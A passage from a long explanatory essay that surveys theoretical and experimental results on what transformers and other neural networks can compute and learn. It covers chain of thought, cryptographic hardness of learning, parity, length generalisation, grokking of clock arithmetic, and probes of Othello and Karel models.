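It follows that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved the converse. An ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in time roughly proportional to the square of the combined length of the input and the chain, so the transformer can't solve anything outside P this way. For codebreaking, this means that if a polynomial-time attack on a cipher exists, some transformer can carry it out, and if none exists, no chain of polynomial length will break the cipher.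 (This only makes sense for ciphers whose keys can grow. With a fixed key length, the number of keys to try is also fixed.)

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the length of its chain grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a short chain adds very little. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without relying on any unproven conjecture that some problems are solvable in about n^1.01 steps but not in about n, and that the same holds for longer chains. Since a transformer without a chain can do no more than one with about n steps, it follows that a polynomial-length chain lets a transformer solve some problems it couldn't solve without one. The claim that the cup puzzle is one of these problems still rests on the belief that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, because the theorem doesn't show it.

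Merrill and Sabharwal had to idealise the transformer somewhat. Their model's precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain, and its attention falls entirely on the best-matching positions, whereas real transformers give every position at least a little attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with this second kind of attention can also simulate any Turing machine, provided they have a suitable way to encode the distance between positions.

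### Real networks are finite

One objection is that no real network is a Turing machine. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). It can therefore be in only finitely many states, while a Turing machine has an unlimited tape.

Real networks have a finite number of states, but so does a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, and people still call it a general-purpose computer. When a problem is too big for the laptop, the owner can add memory without redesigning the processor. The objection also applies to the TC⁰ bound, which holds only for sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that transformers might solve hard problems when the input is short. Anyone who dismisses the positive results because real networks are finite should therefore dismiss the negative ones too.

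The comparison with a laptop works only if extra memory is all the network needs. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most of the proofs need more, because longer inputs require higher precision or a longer window, which they regard as switching to a different network. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) fits the comparison better, because the weights and precision stay fixed and the window grows only in line with the memory the Turing machine uses. Cui and colleagues still count this as a changing network. That seems a little strict, since a longer window with the same weights is much like extra memory, but they are right that deployed models have a fixed window.

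The computing power of a system with a fixed window depends largely on what it does with text that no longer fits. Cui and colleagues show that if the system replaces the old text with a summary of limited size, it is only a finite automaton. It could still track the five cups forever, since their current order is a complete summary of all the swaps. But it couldn't check whether two strings of any length are identical. If the network can read and write an external memory, the system can have the full power of a Turing machine.

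*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, partly because rounding eventually makes the codes for different positions repeat. But an agent built from such transformers, with a memory and some simple tools, can simulate any Turing machine.

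However, this may be mostly due to the tools. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever its network does. A coding agent with an interpreter would be Turing-complete even if its network had random weights, so Turing-completeness is no evidence that the network can program.

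## What mathematics says networks can learn from examples

Training can fail to find suitable weights because the examples contain too little information to determine them, or because finding them would take too long. With ciphers, the examples usually contain enough information. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Rivest, 1991) repeats Claude Shannon's formula for how much intercepted text leaves only one plausible key, which is the key's length in bits divided by the redundancy of the language. Rivest puts the redundancy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, so a 128-bit key requires about 56 letters. One intercepted sentence is therefore usually enough to determine the key, but an attacker who tries keys one by one could need 2¹²⁸ attempts to find it.

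### Learning in Valiant's sense

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, precisely defined efficient learning. A learner sees random examples of an unknown rule from a known class of rules and must, with high probability, produce a program that gives the right answer on nearly all new examples from the same source. Researchers now call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. The running time must be polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the rule and the accuracy required, so a method whose running time doubles with each extra input doesn't qualify.

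Suppose a bank approves a loan only if certain conditions all hold, such as "has a job" and "has never been bankrupt". The learner sees 20 yes-or-no facts about each approved applicant. It starts with all 40 possible conditions, two for each fact, and deletes every condition that an approved applicant fails. It deletes 20 after seeing the first applicant. After that, it deletes at least one more each time it sees an approved applicant whom its current rule would wrongly reject.

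Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) examples are enough for this kind of process, where S is the number of conditions that may still need deleting and 1/h is both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. With S = 20 and h = 100, that is about 4,900 approved applicants. The learner then has at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that rejects fewer than 1% of the people the bank would approve. The rule never approves anyone the bank would reject, because the learner never deletes a condition the bank uses. There are about a million possible combinations of 20 facts, so the learner needs far fewer examples than it would to fill in a table of every combination.

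The learner must succeed for every rule in the class and every source of examples, but it is tested only on new examples from the same source as its training examples. Marcus's networks, which learned to copy even numbers and failed on odd ones, would count as successful learners if the source produced only even numbers. The failures below are worse because the learner fails on new examples of the same kind it trained on. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, focuses on which functions efficient algorithms can and can't learn.

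### Why nobody can learn a secure cipher from examples

Valiant pointed out that cryptography is a source of unlearnable functions. Suppose a cipher stays secure even against an attacker who can have any message encrypted on request. Then its encryption function is unlearnable, meaning that no efficient method can turn the resulting examples into a program that approximates it.

In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to turn a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, into a family of functions, each selected by a short key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a completely random function, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

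Suppose a network trained on examples could predict one bit of the output on new inputs with 51% accuracy. On 100,000 such inputs it would get about 51,000 right, whereas on a random function it would get about 50,000, give or take a few hundred. The network would therefore be a distinguisher, which the definition rules out.

The definition applies to any efficient algorithm, including a neural network, however it works. It also applies to human cryptanalysts, unless people can do something that no efficient algorithm can imitate. So if a network finds no pattern in the output of a secure cipher, that is no evidence that networks can't reason.

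Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended the argument to much simpler functions. One of their examples uses RSA, a public-key system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. In a toy version, Alice publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice knows that 33 = 3 × 11, which lets her work out the secret exponent, 7. She computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4.

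Eve, an eavesdropper, can make her own training data. She encrypts 4, gets 31 and records that 31 decrypts to 4. She can repeat this with other numbers, which gives her a practically unlimited supply of correct examples of Alice's decryption function. If she had an efficient learner for such functions, she could read Bob's messages. With 33 she could just list every case, but real RSA numbers have hundreds of digits. The learner wouldn't need to be accurate. Kearns and Valiant cite a proof that anyone who can predict the last binary digit of the message noticeably better than chance can efficiently recover the whole message.

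Alice's function is fairly simple, and Kearns and Valiant simplified it further by adding the repeated squares of the encrypted number to each example, which Eve can compute for herself. For 31, the remainders are 31, 4 and 16. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice only has to multiply them, and 31 × 4 × 16 = 1,984 again leaves a remainder of 4. TC⁰ circuits, which can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, can do this calculation. So if RSA is secure, no method can efficiently learn every function in even this limited class.

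These results rest on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. The theorems show only that some functions in a class are hard to learn. They have little bearing on most programming, because sorting routines and payroll programs, unlike ciphers, aren't designed to hide every pattern.

### An easy problem that defeats gradient descent

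Gradient descent can also fail on problems that other methods solve easily. In the parity problem, someone picks a secret subset of n bits. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of the secret bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the secret subset is bits 2, 3 and 5, the input 10111 has the label 0, because those bits are 0, 1 and 1.

Thirty bits have 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs. For instance, {2, 3, 5} and {2, 3} agree only when bit 5 is 0. A guess that is wrong about a single bit therefore scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, so the score can't show that the guess was close.

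In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a limit on how much the gradient can vary with the secret subset. If the weights are held fixed and the gradient is computed for each possible subset, the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is at most G²/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits and G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With G = 1, the typical distance is at most about 0.00003 for 30 bits and about 10⁻¹⁵ for 100 bits. An ordinary 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, so rounding would usually erase a difference as small as 10⁻¹⁵. The weights then move in practically the same direction whatever the secret subset is.

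This is because, with squared error, the secret subset affects the slope for a weight only through the correlation between the labels and the output's sensitivity to that weight. The parity functions have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions. Much as in Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the sensitivity's correlations with all of them add up to no more than the sensitivity's average square. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so the average squared correlation is almost zero. A larger network may have a larger G, but G would have to grow exponentially to make up for this.

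Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with one hidden layer wide enough to represent every parity function. Accuracy got worse as they added bits, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance. Abbe and Sandon ran a similar test with pictures in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). Each picture was a 13 × 13 grid of squares coloured black or white at random, and the label depended on whether the number of black squares was even. The network learned its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

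School algebra solves the problem with far fewer examples. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret subset is bits 1 and 3. This method, called Gaussian elimination, needs only slightly more than n random examples. For 30 bits, 40 examples suffice more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. For the grids, which have 169 squares, 1,000 pictures were more than enough.

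The failure here comes from the training method, because the examples contain the answer and another efficient method finds it. With a secure cipher, every efficient method fails.

Parity gets much harder to learn if some labels are wrong, because Gaussian elimination combines the errors along with the equations. A related problem, called learning with errors, replaces odd and even with remainders after division by a number q, and adds a small random error to each answer. Recent encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on its difficulty. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) calculated that the variance of the gradient would be around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for problems of a realistic size.

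That figure assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over all possible values. Takhanov's limit on the variance is then about q^(1−n/2), leaving out some factors that depend on the network. If the inputs only range from 0 to a − 1, the limit is about q × a^(−n/2). For a small problem with q around 1,000 and n = 20, evenly spread inputs give a limit of about 10⁻²⁷, while inputs of only 0 and 1 give a limit of about 1, which is too large to rule out a useful gradient. Neural attacks on learning with errors therefore start by converting the examples into a more favourable form.

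### Gradient descent as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon proved that if any algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from random examples, some network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately by gradient descent, using one example per step. The difficulty with parity therefore doesn't show that gradient descent is an inherently weak way to learn.

Abbe and Sandon's starting network is a small computer. Some of its parts carry out calculations, and training leaves their weights almost unchanged. Other parts serve as memory, and a gradient step on an example records it there by changing particular weights. Once the network has stored enough examples, it runs the learning algorithm on them and answers the new question. For parity, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination. The starting weights don't depend on the secret subset, so they don't already contain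 the answer.

The construction relies on seeing examples one at a time. Gradient descent on the average of all examples mixes their information, and Abbe and Sandon proved that with a tiny amount of added noise, it can't learn parity in a polynomial number of steps, whatever the starting weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) relates the difference to numerical precision. In a batch of 1,000 examples, each contributes only a thousandth of the average, so coarse rounding can erase the information specific to it. With enough precision, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner even with large batches.

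Nobody would train a network this way in practice. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". One version of the proof uses a step size of about 10⁸³, compared with 0.01 in the number-doubling example earlier. Running the learning algorithm directly would take much less computation. Abbe and Sandon believe networks with ordinary random starting weights can't learn parity in polynomial time.

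Still, the theorem refutes the general claim that gradient descent can't learn things that other efficient methods can. Anyone who wants to prove such a limit has to make assumptions about the starting weights, the batch size or the precision. The theorem doesn't help gradient descent break a secure cipher, because there is no efficient learner for it to imitate.

Most tasks are also easier to learn than parity. Abbe and Sandon give the example of recognising objects in photographs. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights may already respond slightly to that pixel, and gradient descent can improve on that response.

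### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity is easier to learn if the secret subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits from 30, and gradient descent can learn such parities efficiently as long as the subset stays the same size while the number of bits, n, grows. This suggests a way to learn parities over larger subsets.

Suppose the secret subset contains 15 of the 30 bits, so there are about 155 million possible subsets. Suppose each training example also shows the running results: the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, and so on. Every result after the first is the parity of two values, the previous result and one new bit. At each step, the learner has to find the right pair among at most 43 values (the 30 bits and up to 13 earlier results). That makes at most 903 pairs per step and about 9,000 over all 14 steps. Noam Wies and colleagues,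 and later Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, proved that gradient descent can learn parity when training supplies intermediate steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in an experiment. They gave a network several small images at once, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. One version learned only from the final answer. Another also learned from the correct slope for each image, but still had to combine the slopes by itself. The second version did much better after 2,500 training steps than the first did after 20,000. When the network was given enough images at once, the first version made no progress at all.

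But someone has to know the steps. Whoever writes out the running parities must already know the secret subset, and the answer to the learner's problem is then spread across its training data. Valiant foresaw this in 1984, writing that if learners can acquire only simple concepts directly, a good teacher would have to arrange the intermediate ones "in the manner of a programmer".

Textbooks already break programming problems into parts, and programmers divide large programs into small named functions. A language model that learns from this material and writes out a chain of thought is therefore in a much better position than a network that sees only the final output. An encrypted message contains no such help, because it shows only the result of the cipher's last round.

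### Learning from outputs and reasoning from a design

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has the cipher's design as well as messages, and lacks only the key. With the design, the attacker can run the cipher with keys of their own choosing and record its state after every round.

In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) studied what a network can do without that knowledge, when the attacker sees only messages and their encrypted versions. For a fixed key, each output bit of a cipher with 128-bit blocks is a function of 128 input bits, so its full table has 2¹²⁸ rows.

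Weakened ciphers are simpler. After two rounds of AES-128, a widely used standard cipher, each output bit depends on only 32 of the 128 input bits. The published design shows which 32, so an attacker who uses it could cover every case with a table of 2³² rows, or about four billion. A network that isn't given the design has to work out which 96 inputs to ignore, and Bellini and colleagues found that training became exponentially harder as the number of irrelevant inputs grew.

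Bellini and colleagues also conjecture that a network trained on only part of such a table can do no better than guess the rest. This is true for a function picked at random, because the known rows carry no information about the others. That argument doesn't cover ciphers, which aren't picked at random and whose rounds follow a short description. The team's experiments support the conjecture for ciphers but don't prove it.

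A badly designed cipher can be easy to break from its description but hard for a network to learn from examples. Suppose its rounds only move bits around and combine them by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Every output bit is then the parity of some message bits and key bits, however many rounds there are. Anyone who reads the design can write down an equation for each output bit. With a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, a single known message gives 128 equations in the 128 unknown key bits. Gaussian elimination then finds the key, or a set of keys that all encrypt in the same way. A network trained only on messages and their encrypted versions could still fail completely, just as networks fail on parity, and the designer might mistake that failure for a sign of security.

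The hardness theorems apply only to secure ciphers, so they don't rule out learning to break this one. Studying the design of a fully secure cipher won't help an attacker, since the definition of security already assumes the attacker knows everything except the key. But nobody has proved that any cipher in everyday use meets that standard, and cryptanalysts look for flaws by working out how the parts of a design interact. The neural attack on Speck described earlier used some knowledge of the design to undo the last round, and a language model can read the whole specification.

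## Small networks trained on algorithms and programs

The theorems don't establish what ordinary gradient descent finds on ordinary tasks. The direct way to learn this is to train a network and examine it. This is hard with a commercial language model because outsiders can't list everything in its training text. If it multiplies 37 by 48 correctly, it may have calculated the product or memorized it from a web page. Researchers who train a small network from random weights choose every example, so they can hold back certain cases and be sure the network hasn't seen them. They can also sometimes work out exactly what calculation the network performs. But a small network may not behave like a large model, so these experiments are better evidence of what training can find than of what it usually finds.

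### The first networks that ran programs

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained recurrent networks to read short Python programs one character at a time and write the number each program prints. One program sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells that hold information over many steps, and had about 2.5 million weights. Their design included no information about what the characters mean, such as that "+" stands for addition or that 7 comes after 6.

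The order of the examples mattered a lot. Training on easy programs first and then on harder ones sometimes worked worse than training on hard programs throughout. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network that only has to remember five digits spreads them over its whole memory, and then has to rearrange everything to fit a sixth. Mixing in some harder programs from the start worked better, and a network trained this way reached 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers.

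That figure overstates how often the network would get a whole answer right, because it counts single characters and the researchers gave the network the correct earlier digits before each prediction. If errors were independent, 99% per character would make a ten-character answer entirely right about 90% of the time. On another program, four networks trained with different orderings had to calculate 171932 × 19, which is 3266708. They gave 3249998, 3131798, 3390158 and 3100388. All four start with 3 and end with 8. A rough estimate gives the first digit, and 2 × 9 = 18 gives the last, but the middle digits need the whole calculation. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that they didn't know how much their networks relied on memorised pieces, because the test programs were of the same kind as the training programs.

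*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the network with an external memory that Kant described as hard to train. The network learned simple algorithms such as copying and sorting from inputs and outputs alone. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) reports that it clearly outperformed an LSTM without the memory, and that the LSTM did poorly on longer inputs.

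The memory didn't guarantee success on long inputs, though. *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), a separate paper about the copying task, describes a network trained on sequences of 1 to 20 items. It copied 20 items almost perfectly, made a few errors at 30 and 50, and failed badly at 120. The same design, trained on a slightly different selection of sequences, copied 120 items with high confidence. So the design has weights that can copy long sequences, but training produces them only some of the time.

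*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) gave the network much more help by training it on execution traces, which record every step an algorithm takes. At each step, the network receives the state of the problem and the name of the current subprogram, and predicts which subprogram to run next, with which inputs, and whether to stop. A trace for 47 + 38 might record adding 7 and 8, writing 5, carrying 1 and moving one column to the left, whereas an ordinary training example would show only the answer, 85.

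*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) extended this approach with subprograms that call themselves. An addition routine could handle one column and then call itself on the remaining columns, so a hundred-digit sum would repeat one learned step a hundred times. As with the parity problem, this works only if someone already knows the algorithm and can write out its steps for the network to learn.

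### Inputs longer than the training examples

Networks that have learned to multiply three-digit numbers often can't multiply six-digit ones, whereas a person who has learned long multiplication can, slowly and with some mistakes. This failure is some of the best evidence for the view that networks learn patterns instead of rules.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could learn multiplication. GPT-3 was large and already trained, but they controlled its further training closely. They gave it about 1.8 million multiplication questions, of up to three digits by three or four by two, and held back a tenth of the questions for testing. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

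Dziri and colleagues then trained it on worked solutions that spelled out each step of long multiplication. It again scored almost perfectly on problems of familiar sizes and failed completely on larger ones. Accuracy on larger problems didn't improve even when they kept training long after the scores had levelled off. That extra training cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked ones.

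"Faith and Fate" argues that the model matches pieces of a calculation to pieces it has seen in training. The researchers calculated which digits of a product a simple pattern could predict, and found that the first and last were the easiest. The model learned these patterns, much as the LSTMs in 2014 seem to have done.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that transformers may be inherently limited on problems with many dependent steps. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that one model failed under several kinds of training. The model might still succeed with a different way of writing the problem or marking each digit's position, and later work tried both.

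*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) helps explain why a network can be right on inputs of one length and wrong on inputs of another. In the two-cup puzzle, a recurrent network can follow the swaps one at a time, while a transformer with few layers can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd. The paper proves that such shortcuts, which replace many steps with a few parallel layers, are very common, and finds that transformers trained by gradient descent learn them.

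Such a shortcut can be exactly right for every sequence up to a given length. But if the training sequences have at most 20 swaps and the network learns whether each count from 0 to 20 is odd as a separate fact, its training doesn't determine what it does with 21 swaps.

### Which algorithms transfer to longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a way to predict which algorithms a transformer can learn to apply to inputs longer than those it was trained on. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language without loops or branches, whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

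*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises results on which tasks transfer well to longer inputs. Counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a sequence without repeats do, but addition, parity (here over all the bits, not a secret subset) and copying a sequence with repeats do not.

The difference between the two copying tasks illustrates the prediction. To copy D, A, F, C, a network that has just written A can find A in the original and write whatever comes next, which works at any length. In A, B, A, C, however, A is followed first by B and then by C, so the network must also track its position, and its method for doing that may fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

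The conjecture also suggests a remedy, rewriting the problem so that a simple RASP-L program can solve it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* claims to be the first to show transformers trained from scratch transferring strongly to longer inputs on addition and parity. The existence of a suitable program doesn't guarantee success. A simple RASP-L program can sort, but some of the networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained to sort failed on longer lists, depending on their random starting weights.

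*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* runs the same transformer layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems, so the amount of sequential computation isn't fixed. The training examples give only final answers, but the method also needs the number of repetitions each problem requires. It outperformed the baselines on longer inputs.

Many such remedies existed for arithmetic by late 2025. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews them and finds that transformers typically reached two to three times the trained length, with high but imperfect accuracy. Its own models were trained on numbers of at most five digits, using data more detailed than inputs and outputs alone. They then made no errors on the long examples of one type that the researchers could test.

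In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) proved that their network can give correct answers for inputs of any length. It evaluates logical expressions such as (true AND false) OR (NOT false). One pass simplifies the innermost parts to leave "false OR true", and another pass gives "true". The network has only 280 adjustable weights for this task. Trained on expressions one or two levels deep, it learned weights that give exact answers at any depth. Variants of the design also scored 100% on modular arithmetic and nested list operations.

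This shows that gradient descent can sometimes find an exact rule from short examples. But the researchers built repeated simplification into the network, so training only had to supply the details. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) similarly applies one shared network repeatedly to a program's state so that it can handle programs of different lengths. A general-purpose transformer has no such structure, and nobody has shown that ordinary training reliably produces it.

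### A circuit for clock arithmetic

Success on new inputs is only indirect evidence that a network has learned a rule. In a few cases, researchers have found the rule itself in the network's weights. The best-known case is modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 13. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

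The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every other pair wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The method the network learned is easiest to follow on the 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes a turn of 270° and 5 becomes a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

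The network doesn't add the angles directly. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. For a clock hand one unit long, the cosine is the height of the tip above the centre and the sine is its distance to the right. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

- cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5.
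- sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b. This gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

A tip 0.5 above the centre and 0.87 to the right is at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the tip. The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1. But 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock, each 30° away, score 0.87, so the margin is small. On a clock with 113 positions, the neighbouring answers would score more than 0.998.

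The network solves this problem by using several clocks at different speeds. If the hand of a second clock moves five hours for every hour on the first, 3 is 150° away from the right answer, 2, and scores −0.87, which cancels its score on the first clock. Across both clocks, the right answer scores a total of 2, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The trained network mainly used five clocks, running at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic speed. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

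Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key speeds, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. When they replaced the network's final scores with the ones the formula predicts, the error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the network's small departures from the formula were apparently noise.

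They could also see that the parts of the method grew steadily during the long period when test accuracy was low. Accuracy jumped suddenly later, as weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Researchers also used this explanation to predict that a network could later lose its general solution, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

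The experiment is good evidence against the argument that fitting examples can't produce a rule. The network had already memorized all the training pairs, so they alone didn't force it to learn a rule. The preference for small weights led it to learn one. But the test was limited because all the inputs came from the same 113 symbols and none was longer than the training pairs. Dziri and colleagues prolonged GPT-3's training on multiplication in the hope of a similar late improvement, but saw none.

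Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". Both arrange numbers in circles but combine them differently.

### A game board inferred from moves

Most networks are too complicated to take apart in this way, so researchers often use probes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied them to a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns to place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

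The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, such as "C5", in 20 million random legal games. It was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time.

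They then trained a probe for each square to tell from the network's internal activity whether the square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. On a network with random weights, the error was about 26%, so training the network had made the board much easier to read from its activity.

In the most important test, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe's reading for one square changed, such as from white to black, and then let the network continue. If the network used this internal board, its predictions should fit the altered position, and they did. Measured against that position, its predicted legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The average was 0.06 errors for positions that can't arise in a legal game, so the network wasn't just recalling familiar positions.

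Simpler probes, which could only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, had failed with error rates above 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it did. The network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and simple probes worked when researchers used them to look for "mine" and "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other models with a different method and found evidence that they also represent the board.

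### A robot that follows programs

A program also has a hidden state, the set of values it holds after each instruction. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) studied whether a language model tracks that state when its training text never shows it.

They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It had no loops or conditions. They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random 8 × 8 grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but included none of the intermediate grids.

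Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million weights to predict this text, then had it write programs for 10,000 new sets of grids. At the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned every starting grid into the right final grid. During the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs that were right about 10% of the time. Its programs then became more varied, with little gain in accuracy, and in the last quarter of training accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%. The finished model tended to write shorter programs than the ones it had trained on, so it wasn't simply reproducing their style.

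This experiment counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a developer would have to equip a model to interpret tests, because the model learned to use inputs and outputs through ordinary text prediction. But it doesn't refute their Java example, in which the model had no inputs or outputs to learn from.

Jin and Rinard recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote each operation, then used probes to predict from that activity which way the robot would then be facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. On a score combining the three accuracies, a simple linear probe got 63.2%, and the strongest probe, a small network with two hidden layers, got 82.3%. The scores rose as the model got better at writing correct programs. The probes were also fairly accurate on the robot's state after one to five operations, even though every training program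 had at least six.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activity might contain only a list of the operations so far, which the probe had learned to run. They kept the model and its recorded activity the same but changed what the operations meant, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict that. They reasoned that if the activity were only a list, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well. One version swapped left and right, and another changed all five operations, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example.

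| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse with the new meanings in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents what the programs do. The gap was small when only left and right were swapped, which they say is to be expected because the robot's path is then usually a mirror image of the original, and a probe can easily compute that.

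But the final grids complicate this test because they were in the model's input while it wrote, and they reflect the original meanings. The model's activity may therefore have contained clues about the robot's real path that were less useful for the altered one. Jin and Rinard then replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process the original programs. For the current state, the gap for swapped left and right fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 points. The gap with all five meanings changed remained between 7 and 12.5 points.

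Another possible explanation for the remaining gap is that the robot's direction is harder to track in the changed language, whatever the model represents. Two of the five operations turn the robot in the original language, but four do when all five meanings are changed. The detailed results fit this explanation. With the final grids hidden, the linear probe lost about 25 points on direction for states after two operations, but less than 4 on position and about 1 on obstacles. However, in the main experiment the gap was close to zero midway through training and grew as the model learned to write correct programs. If the harder task were the cause, the gap might have appeared earlier, although the probes were also at their weakest then.

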